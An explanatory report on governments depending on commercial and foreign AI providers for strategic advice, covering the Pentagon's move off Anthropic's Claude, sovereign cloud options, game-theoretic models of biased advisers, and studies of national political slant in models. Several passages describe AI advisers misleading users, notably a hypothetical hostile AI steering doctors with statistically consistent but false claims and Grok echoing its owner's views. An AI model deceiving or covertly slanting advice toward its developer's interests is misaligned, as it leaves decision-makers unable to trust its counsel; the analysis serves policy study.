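# State Dependence on Foreign or Commercial AI Providers for Strategic Advice

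## What it means for a state to depend on a model provider

Governments use AI models built by private companies to analyse intelligence, test plans and draft policy advice. The United States and China together control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, so most governments that want a leading model have to get it from a company abroad. The US government also buys from private companies, but they are American. In both cases the state relies on a provider, the company that develops the model and supplies it to the government directly or through a contractor. This reliance matters most where the model contributes to strategic advice, which means analysis or recommendations on a state's major choices in defence, diplomacy, intelligence or economic security.

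The fullest public record concerns Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, which dates its support for the US military to June 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive in February 2026, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses at the Pentagon and other national security agencies. (The Department of War has been the Pentagon's official name since September 2025.) Amodei had reason to stress Claude's value because the Pentagon was threatening to drop it. But *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that until shortly before then, Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Amodei named no particular decision, so how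 much Claude contributed to any one plan remains unknown. The Pentagon has since moved most of this work to other companies, after a dispute over what it could use Claude for.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes that would, among other aims, "enhance military decision making". The prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork on the agreements, which The Intercept sued to obtain. For unclassified work the Pentagon runs a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which added OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The platform now offers ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Google's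 Gemini to some 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official with access to GenAI.mil described a standing order for the official's own team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Under such a rule, a model can influence advice even when nobody has asked the model for advice.

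Political leaders also consult commercial chatbots directly. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a "second opinion", asking, for example, what other countries had done (Min, August 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

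*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces a TIME magazine passage reporting that US President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok in December 2025 during a meeting with Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month. According to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), the account of Grok's answer rests on one unnamed official, and no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

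Much government use of AI is not for strategic advice. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that a Downing Street aide asked ChatGPT for comments on a speech draft in November 2026. The government said it had not used the suggestions, which would have mattered little even if it had.

### The parties, and who shapes an answer

A government user seldom depends on the model provider alone. US forces use the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software from the contractor Palantir, which included Claude until 2026. An officer using Maven therefore relied on Palantir for the software, Anthropic for the model and a cloud host for the computers. The officer also depended on the provider's home state, the state whose law binds the provider. In this case, the home state and the user were the same government.

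In Europe, different companies usually run the cloud service and develop the model. The French company S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud in France on Google's technology. If a French ministry ran an American model there, it would deal with a French operator, but the model's developer would still answer to the US government.

The provider has the most influence over the content of an answer, and it exerts that influence at several stages. In training, the company adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of text well; the choice of text affects which facts and viewpoints the model reproduces. In tuning, people or other models demonstrate and grade answers according to the provider's idea of a good one, which determines much of the model's caution, tone and readiness to refuse. The provider or the contractor also places operating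 instructions ahead of every question, usually out of the user's sight, and anyone with access to them can rewrite them in minutes without changing the weights. The provider also releases new versions, so a ministry that tested a model in spring may be consulting a different one by autumn under much the same name.

Grok's history gives an idea of how fast such changes can work. In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote that Musk had altered Grok to stop it from giving "politically correct" responses, and that in July 2025 it produced praise for Adolf Hitler. The Democrats are Trump's political opponents, and the explanation of the cause is theirs, but the antisemitic output is well known.

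### Four ways to receive a model

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and sufficient computing power can run the model. Who can take a model away from a government therefore depends a good deal on how the government receives it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access: the model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers, and the user connects to it | The provider and its cloud host | The provider or the host, at once; the home state, by an order to either |
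| Dedicated government cloud: separate computers for state customers, under a cloud company or a local partner | The provider and the cloud's operator | The operator or the provider; the home state, so far as its law reaches them |
| Copy on an isolated network: the model runs inside a secure facility with no outside connection | The provider keeps the original; a copy sits on machines inside the facility | Whoever runs the facility; the provider can end the licence and withhold updates |
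| Weights on the state's own hardware | The state | The state |

Kristersson's ChatGPT was ordinary hosted access, on servers in the United States.

Government clouds vary much more. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the big American companies sell under the label of sovereignty. In one version, the American company still runs the cloud but stores the data locally and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and Meinhardt and colleagues read such commitments as an implicit admission that American law still applies to these clouds. In the other version, a local company such as S3NS operates the cloud, which is meant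 to block foreign demands for data. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the two, because only EU residents operate it but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries.

A provider can still control a model that runs in a separate cloud. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as TechInformed describes it, allows use only in the cloud and not on devices in the field. OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model), and can update them. It keeps this control even though the customer is its own government, and a powerful one.

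Isolated networks are mostly for defence and intelligence agencies. Cleared local staff run them, and one purpose is to keep the service running if someone abroad triggers a "kill switch". Meinhardt and colleagues mention systems in Malaysia and Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. They doubt that every such network is as isolated as its seller suggests, and they note that many European defence agencies may still face a kill-switch risk because their systems rely so heavily on American cloud companies. Many of these installations are secret, so outsiders rarely learn what rights the customer has over its copy of the model. Isolated networks are also not always distinct from government clouds, because cloud companies build and run classified clouds too. An isolated model that nobody updates falls behind its rivals, which improve every few months.

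A state has the most control over a model when it holds the weights on its own hardware, because nobody can take back a file the state already has. It can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may run subject to a licence, or build or fund a sovereign model to depend less on foreign providers. Foreign governments can still restrict its supply of chips, as when American export controls on Nvidia's products delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Some models are also not available to hold in this way. OpenAI's programme for foreign governments lets them adapt its proprietary models to local languages and data, but they cannot inspect or retrain the underlying system, and the company has said it does not aim to help countries own their models.

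### How much a state depends on its provider

A state's dependence on a provider is determined by what the state would lose if the provider left and how quickly it could replace the loss. Heavy use alone does not make a state dependent. Kristersson, for example, used ChatGPT often but could have switched to Le Chat in a minute.

The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is the best measure so far of how hard it is to change providers. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the US government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and allowed up to six months for the transition. On 10 September, two weeks past that limit, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had changed over months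 earlier. Michael had negotiated against Anthropic and had every reason to make the move look easy, so it was probably at least as hard as his figure suggests. Even by his account, a very well-funded customer with three rival domestic providers under contract needed more than six months.

The other half of the measure, what the Pentagon lost, is harder to judge. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. If that is right, the Pentagon lost more time and effort than quality in the change, but no published test confirms it. Michael also said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", since any single provider can fall behind its competitors. Dependence can therefore harm a state even if neither side ends the arrangement.

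The arrangement that gives a government the most from a model is likely to be the hardest to leave. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do what took four hours on government systems. The official said this was because staff could not, at the time, build agents with GenAI.mil or connect it to their email. A plain chat window like that is easy to swap for another. Once an agency has built its daily work around one model's particular behaviour, replacing the provider means rebuilding and retesting that work, which takes more money and time and causes a greater loss of capability.

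A state outside the United States may also have to look beyond American companies for a replacement. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the strongest rivals of the big American companies are other American companies. A ministry with contracts at three of them can replace one that goes bankrupt, but those contracts don't protect it from a US government decision that binds all three. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, one of the researchers behind the survey of sovereignty products, compares changing providers to changing cable companies, but with a country's whole AI infrastructure at stake.

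### Four exposures

Dependence opens a state to four kinds of harm, and they do not always come together.

Slant is a systematic bias in a model's advice, intended or not. It can enter at any point where the provider shapes an answer. It is hard to notice in a single conversation because a slanted answer can be fluent, relevant and mostly true.

Observation means that the provider, the host or a government with power over them can learn from what the state asks. Questions can reveal intentions even when they contain no secrets. This applies even to Kristersson's use of a chatbot, though his press secretary said that nothing security-sensitive went into it and that it served "more as a sounding board". Anyone who read Trump's reported question about Maduro would have learned weeks in advance that the president was considering capturing him. Such knowledge can be worth money. The Justice Department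 has charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, as House Judiciary Democrats note in their letter.

Terms are the conditions on which the provider supplies the model. The most important is the usage policy, the part of the contract that sets out what customers may do with the model. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. Even reasonable terms can give a company some influence over what a state can do.

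Stoppage is the end of supply, which the provider, the host or the home state may cause. A provider may cut off customers voluntarily. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those customers were businesses, not ministries, but a provider willing to lose that much revenue over a customer's political ties could also cut off a government.

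All four exist with both domestic and foreign providers, but a state has more power over a domestic company. The US government cancelled Anthropic's contracts, declared it a supply chain risk and, by Amodei's account, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. A foreign customer has no comparable powers. It can negotiate, complain through diplomats or take its money elsewhere, while the provider's home state could use its powers over the company against that customer. The risk is greater where the company and its government work closely together. OpenAI, for example, coordinates its programme for foreign governments with the US government.

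A company can be subject to a state's laws without sharing its interests. The Democrats' letter cites Musk's business in China and China's support for Maduro. Tesla, Musk's car company, earned about 17 per cent of its revenue in China in the second quarter of 2026. The episode is weak evidence of a slant towards Beijing, since Grok's reported answer was, if anything, encouraging to a president who wanted Maduro gone. But Trump could not have told from the answer alone whether it was slanted, and a Swedish prime minister asking an American model about American policy would have the same problem.

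## What can be learned from an adviser with interests of its own

A government can still use a model's advice if it suspects the advice is slanted. Ministers have long listened to generals, lobbyists and allies with interests of their own, and economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from such advisers. This depends mostly on how the adviser's interests affect the advice.

### An adviser who chooses the words case by case

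Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) contains the standard model of what economists call cheap talk. An adviser knows something that the decision-maker does not, and can say anything about it, because no statement carries a penalty and nobody can check the claim.

Suppose a defence ministry has to decide how much computing power to buy, on a scale from 0, the least that could be right, to 1, the most. Before it takes advice, the ministry considers every value on the scale equally likely to be right. The provider knows the right value, but because it sells computing power, it always wants the ministry to buy a fixed amount, b, more than that. The ministry knows this. The ministry's loss is the square of the distance between what it buys and the right value, and the provider's loss is the square of the distance between what the ministry buys and the right value plus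 b.

Suppose the right value is 0.40 and the provider wants the ministry to choose a value 0.05 higher (b = 1/20). If the ministry took figures at face value, the provider would say 0.45. If the ministry expected this and subtracted 0.05, the provider would say 0.50 and get its way again. Each correction gives the provider a reason to exaggerate more, so the ministry ends up learning nothing from exact figures.

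Vague statements survive better. A provider that can say only "low", "middle" or "high" cannot push the ministry up by 0.05. It can only push it into the next category, which may be much further than the provider wants to go. Crawford and Sobel proved that every stable outcome has this form: the adviser reveals which interval the truth lies in and nothing finer. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

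In the ministry's case, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the shortest has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. For b = 1/20 and three intervals, the lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut points fall near 0.133 and 0.467. The ministry buys the midpoint of whichever interval the provider names, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. At a cut point, the provider is indifferent between naming the interval above and the one below. If the right value is 0.133, for example, the provider wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. A fourth interval is impossible because the shortest would have a length of −0.05.

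An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the ministry's expected loss, and the three intervals together add 0.0159. Without advice, the ministry would buy 0.5 and its expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833. Biased advice therefore reduces its typical error (the square root of the expected loss) from 0.29 to 0.13. This is the best result the ministry can hope for, but less informative outcomes are also stable, including one in which the provider gives meaningless advice and the ministry ignores it.

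As b grows, the provider can send fewer informative messages. In the two-message case, which Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) restate in *Noisy talk*, the single cut point lies at (1 − 4b)/2, which reaches zero when b is 1/4. From there on, the provider would say "high" whatever the truth was, so the ministry would learn nothing from the message.

| Provider's bias (b) | Most messages the ministry can tell apart | Ministry's loss with advice | Ministry's loss if the provider decides |
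|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The last column shows what happens if the ministry lets the provider decide. The provider then buys exactly b too much every time, and the ministry loses b². For b = 1/20 that is 0.0025, less than a sixth of what the ministry loses by listening and deciding for itself. The provider no longer has any reason to hide what it knows, so the whole loss comes from its bias. Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), found that delegation is generally better than communication unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully. In the ministry's case, delegation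 is better until b reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, the ministry does better to ignore the provider altogether.

This result counts against the view that a human signature at the end makes biased advice safe. But it is a poor argument for letting a foreign company's model decide, because it assumes that the ministry knows the adviser's bias, b. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.50. The expected loss from delegation is then 0.126, while a ministry that decides alone never expects to lose more than 0.083. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extended the cheap-talk model to an expert whose bias is uncertain and found that the decision-maker may prefer communication to delegation. The basic cheap-talk model also leaves out the ministry's own knowledge, which delegation wastes, and the question of who answers to parliament for the result.

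The cheap-talk model may also understate how much a government can learn from a provider, since a company caught misleading the government could lose its contract. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, adds a penalty for misreporting. According to Blume and colleagues, Kartik found that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, only the most informative of Crawford and Sobel's outcomes can remain. A slight fear of exposure may therefore be enough for the ministry to get its three messages rather than none.

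### An adviser who fixes a rule in advance

A provider may instead decide how its model will answer before anyone asks the question. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analysed such advisers using the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run but must report the result honestly. The same example applies to a government deciding on a policy.

Suppose the government believes that a proposed policy has a 30 per cent chance of being good, and that it adopts any policy that is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. The provider wants the policy adopted whether or not it is good. Without advice, the government rejects every such proposal. If the provider commits to complete honesty, the government adopts 30 per cent of them. The provider's best rule is to recommend every good policy and three in seven of the bad ones.

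Out of 100 such policies, the model recommends all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones, and advises against the other 40. A recommendation is then right exactly half the time, which is just enough for the government to act on it. Although the government knows the rule and reasons perfectly, it adopts 60 policies, twice as many as it should. It is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if it had rejected everything without asking, so all of the benefit of the advice goes to the provider.

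Yachbes and Tardos (2026) extended this to an AI adviser and many yes-or-no questions in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. When the questions are independent, the user still gains nothing. With ten policies at 30 per cent each, the government gets seven right with or without the advice. If the questions are related, so that the answer to one is a clue to another, the user can gain something, but the paper's upper limit for this example is 8.5 out of ten.

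When the model advises against a policy that the provider wants adopted, the government can be certain that the policy is bad, because the provider would never have the model advise against a good one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that whenever a listener takes the action the adviser likes least, the listener can be certain that it is the right choice. The government therefore has more reason to trust advice that goes against the provider's interest than advice that serves it.

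The government can also become harder to convince. The provider can secure adoption with a probability equal to the government's prior belief that the policy is good divided by the confidence it requires before adopting, here 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If the government could bind itself to demand 80 per cent confidence, that probability would fall to 37.5 per cent, and the government would make the right decision 92.5 per cent of the time. The commitment would be hard to keep because the government would sometimes have to reject a policy it thought more likely good than bad.

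Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the provider being unable to change the message once it knows the facts. Without that commitment, a provider that always wants adoption would recommend everything, so the government would ignore its recommendations and adopt nothing. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies an intermediate case, in which the adviser announces a rule but sometimes overrides it without the listener's knowledge. In the 30 per cent example, the provider can override the rule up to three times in seven and still secure adoption 60 per cent of the time, if it makes the announced rule stricter to compensate. Beyond that, a recommendation can no longer raise the government's confidence to 50 per cent, and the provider loses all influence.

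### A slant that nobody intended

A model can also favour one side simply because of the text it learned from. Such a model will not exaggerate more when the ministry starts correcting for this bias, so the correction can work.

Language models may simply add their bias to the truth even when they have a motive not to. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the role of Crawford and Sobel's adviser and told them the true value, their bias and how the payoffs worked. In theory, an adviser in this position should report only a vague interval. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the figures were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who has seen enough of these messages can subtract the bias and recover the true value.

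Lack of ability does not always explain this. When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, the best of the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of messages. But vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment, because the simulated listener had already learned how to interpret each model's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show what the models would do where vagueness helps them. The researchers also put the bias in the prompt, whereas a ministry has to worry about bias that training has left in a model's weights.

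Suppose the slant is accidental, and the model's answer equals the truth plus an average slant plus a deviation that changes from question to question, with mean zero and variance s². The ministry can estimate the average slant by asking questions to which it knows the answers, and then subtract it. It cannot subtract the deviation, because it doesn't know which way the answer deviates on the question at hand. With an average slant of 0.05 and s = 0.1, the correction reduces the expected squared error from 0.0125 to 0.0100, because the deviation contributes four times as much error as the average slant.

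*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and all three overestimated how likely the events were, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A user could correct for this by subtracting the average error from a model's estimates. This error can be measured because the outcomes of forecasting questions eventually become known, but a ministry that asks whether an alliance is worth keeping may never find out whether the advice was right. The ministry would also have to measure the bias again each time the provider released a new version.

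Asking several models and averaging the answers can reduce the deviation. If n models have the same variance s² and each pair of them has correlation r, the variance of the average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

The formula adds n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divides by n². With s = 0.1, r = 0.5 and three models, it gives a variance of 0.0067, compared with 0.0033 for three independent models. At this correlation, three models reduce the variance only as much as one and a half independent ones would, and even a hundred models would leave it above 0.005.

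The result therefore depends on r. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three developers' models, which would leave 0.0085 of the original 0.0100. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Spiro compared probabilities with outcomes of 0 or 1. If all three models sensibly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, all three are off by 0.7 through bad luck alone. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now.

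Newer models are not necessarily more independent, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. That study measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead measured identical wrong answers as a share of all cases in which at least one model is wrong. A ministry could not use either figure as r in the formula, so it would have to measure r itself on questions like the ones it means to ask.

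Averaging doesn't remove a slant that the models share. If three models are each 0.05 too high on average, their combined estimate will be 0.05 too high as well. Models with opposite slants are more useful, even when the slants are deliberate. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) concludes that several AI advisers whose interests each differ from the user's can together serve the user well if a weighted mix of their interests comes close to the user's own. Two advisers would meet this condition if one wanted the number 0.05 higher and the other wanted it 0.05 lower. The condition fails if all the suppliers want the ministry to buy more, which matters when a government buys from several companies in one country.

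### Which account fits a commercial model

Researchers disagree about whether AI advice is closer to cheap talk or to persuasion. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk, because a model answers after it has seen the question and nobody can hold it to a verified rule. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for persuasion, because tuning on human ratings fixes in advance a way of answering that wins approval. Both are partly right, since the weights bind a model until the next version, but the customer cannot read the rule in them and can only estimate it by testing. *The Compliance Gap* gives a reason to expect a slant towards pleasing users, but this does not necessarily favour the provider, because raters' approval is different from the provider's interest in what a ministry buys.

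Timing is probably the best guide to which of these cases applies. If the provider can rewrite the model's operating instructions after learning what a government is deciding, or its home state can make it do so, the government should treat the answers as cheap talk and put little weight on fine distinctions. A trade negotiation with the home state would be such a case. Persuasion fits subjects in which the provider has a lasting interest, such as AI regulation or government purchases of computing power, because it could build that interest into the model long before any question arrives. For most other questions, accidental slant is the more reasonable assumption, since the same model serves many customers and few of their decisions matter to the provider.

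All three accounts simplify the decisions that governments actually face. A decision such as whether to seize a foreign president cannot be reduced to a point on a line between 0 and 1. An AI model can slant advice on such a decision through the options it lists, the risks it leaves out or the precedents it picks, and a government cannot correct for a missing option by subtracting a bias. The persuasion model fits these decisions best, because it requires only a choice and a belief, but it too takes the list of choices as given. Squared losses, another simplification, make one large error count for more than several small ones, but they hardly describe a mistake that starts a war. Both Crawford and Sobel's model and Kamenica and Gentzkow's also assume that the adviser knows, or can find out, the truth, whereas the AI models in Spiro's study forecast considerably worse than the human crowd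 on Metaculus.

The most doubtful assumption is that the government knows what the provider wants, but some advice is informative even if it doesn't. Blume and colleagues describe work by Morgan and Stocken in which a listener is unsure whether the adviser is biased upward. An unbiased adviser can still report low enough values exactly, much as advice against the policy was reliable in the persuasion example.

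Checking the advice against known facts helps less than one might expect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that works for 40 per cent of patients. Each patient rightly treated counts as a gain of 1, and each wrongly treated as a loss of 1. An AI can see a trait that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and the patients who need the treatment are exactly those in the smaller group. If an honest AI reports this, the doctors treat only that group and gain an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI instead reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This also implies an overall rate of 40 per cent, so it agrees with every record the doctors have. They treat the larger group, where nobody needs it, and lose an average of 0.6 per patient.

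Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many decisions the AI can sway. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI sees only whether a patient has a trait found in 1 per cent of patients, it can cause at most that 1 per cent to be treated wrongly, though an honest AI can then do correspondingly little good. A ministry could limit a model's influence in the same way. But a hospital makes thousands of similar decisions, while a foreign ministry makes a few of very unequal importance, so the ministry would have to base the limit on the stakes of each decision rather than the number of decisions.

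## How a developer's country and business can slant the advice

A slant can come from a model's training text, the feedback used to tune it, the law of the provider's home state or the model's operating instructions. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and Chinese law openly requires it. Researchers have measured slants towards countries in dozens of models, but they have studied much less whether models favour the companies that built them.

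### Training text

State media make up very little of the English text that models learn from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) draws on 118 million articles by state-owned or state-funded outlets, extracted from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training models. Such articles fell from 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025, but the proportion of them from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 per cent. The latest jump came in 2024, when many independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages and most controlled outlets did not. The exact figures depend on how one classifies broadcasters such as Voice of America, which has counted as controlled only since 2025. Under the 2022 classifications, the proportion still rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

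State media supply a far larger share of the pages in some smaller languages: 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 7.8 per cent in Belarusian and 5.3 per cent in Kazakh. If a ministry in Kazakhstan asks a model a question in Kazakh, government outlets may therefore influence the answer more than if it had asked in English.

State-controlled text can be a small share of a training collection but a large share of its text on politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched another public training collection for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, but in up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

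Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training the open-weight model Llama 2 further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that such text can slant a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much the text has slanted commercial models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and text added at the end of training probably affects a model more than the same text scattered throughout.

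For commercial models the evidence is indirect. Nine annotators, who did not know the original language of each answer, compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. They rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also favoured a government more in its country's main language where the press was less free. That is only a correlation, but it fits the Llama 2 experiment.

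This kind of slant does not depend on the provider's nationality. An American company can sell a model that repeats the Chinese government's positions when it answers in Chinese, even if nobody at the company wants it to. A government that controls its own press can therefore influence foreign models without any power over the companies that make them.

The same articles can also reach a model when it searches the web. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and gave them state media articles from one of the countries involved. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, and English-language articles written for foreigners shifted them most. A ministry can reduce this effect by choosing which sources the model searches, but it cannot change what the model read in training.

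### Feedback, law and operating instructions

The people or models that grade answers during tuning can pass their own leanings on to the model being tuned. If they rate cautious answers about sanctions as more balanced than blunt ones, the model becomes cautious about sanctions. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of ideologically slanted tuning data shifted a model's positions, including on topics outside that data. Outsiders seldom see the grading guidelines or the grades, so they can rarely tell how much of a slant comes from tuning and how much from the training text.

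China's content rules are public. Its 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or incites separatism (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. The regulator also audits companies, and a 2025 campaign made several of them tighten their filters.

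Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the questions and BaiChuan 60 per cent, while no American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist.

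Training text alone cannot easily explain this gap, because the Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones in English. The difference between the two groups was larger than the difference between languages. On 30 less sensitive topics, the two groups were much closer. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused only 10 per cent of the time. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less often.

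According to Reuters' *US to mandate AI vendors measure political bias for federal sales* (2025), companies must measure political bias in the language models they sell to US federal agencies, and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into them. This demand is much lighter than China's, but a provider that tunes a model to meet it may well sell the same model to a foreign ministry. The requirement exempts national security systems, where strategic advice matters most.

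*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, added an operating instruction stating that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the stated country was mainland China than when it was the United States. Even a truthful instruction about the customer can therefore slant the advice towards what the model associates with that customer. A ministry could end up receiving its own government's views as advice.

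A model may also base its answers on who developed it. In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some contested questions, such as which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to match the company. If this explanation is right, Grok did this because it identified xAI as its developer, without anyone telling it to follow Musk. xAI then changed the model's operating instructions.

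### Chinese models on Chinese interests

US officials have tested Chinese models for political slant since at least 2025. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes a memo on tests by the State and Commerce Departments. The departments found that Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 were significantly more likely than American models to agree with Beijing's positions, such as those on disputed islands in the South China Sea. According to the memo, each new version of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship.

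In a September 2025 evaluation by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish ministry that tested the model only in Spanish would have found little of this bias.

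CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the DeepSeek evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A government outside the United States could make the same argument about American models. Still, the academics Pan and Xu found a gap in the same direction using different questions and older models, so the department's interest probably does not explain the result.

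These models have all been replaced, and the US government has published little about their successors' slant. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost, and its July assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered hacking. Neither reported a test of political slant. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models had been slow and sporadic. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat for months.

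In a more recent test, from October 2026, Ozerov asked 25 models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and scored the answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). Chinese models had the six most favourable scores, and the old R1 came first. But Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, came seventh, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored less favourable to China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the major areas where violations had been documented.

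An answer counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, presents the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards or favours government authority in general. Some such answers could be correct, so the scores do not measure accuracy. Comparing models is therefore more useful than looking at any one model's position on the scale.

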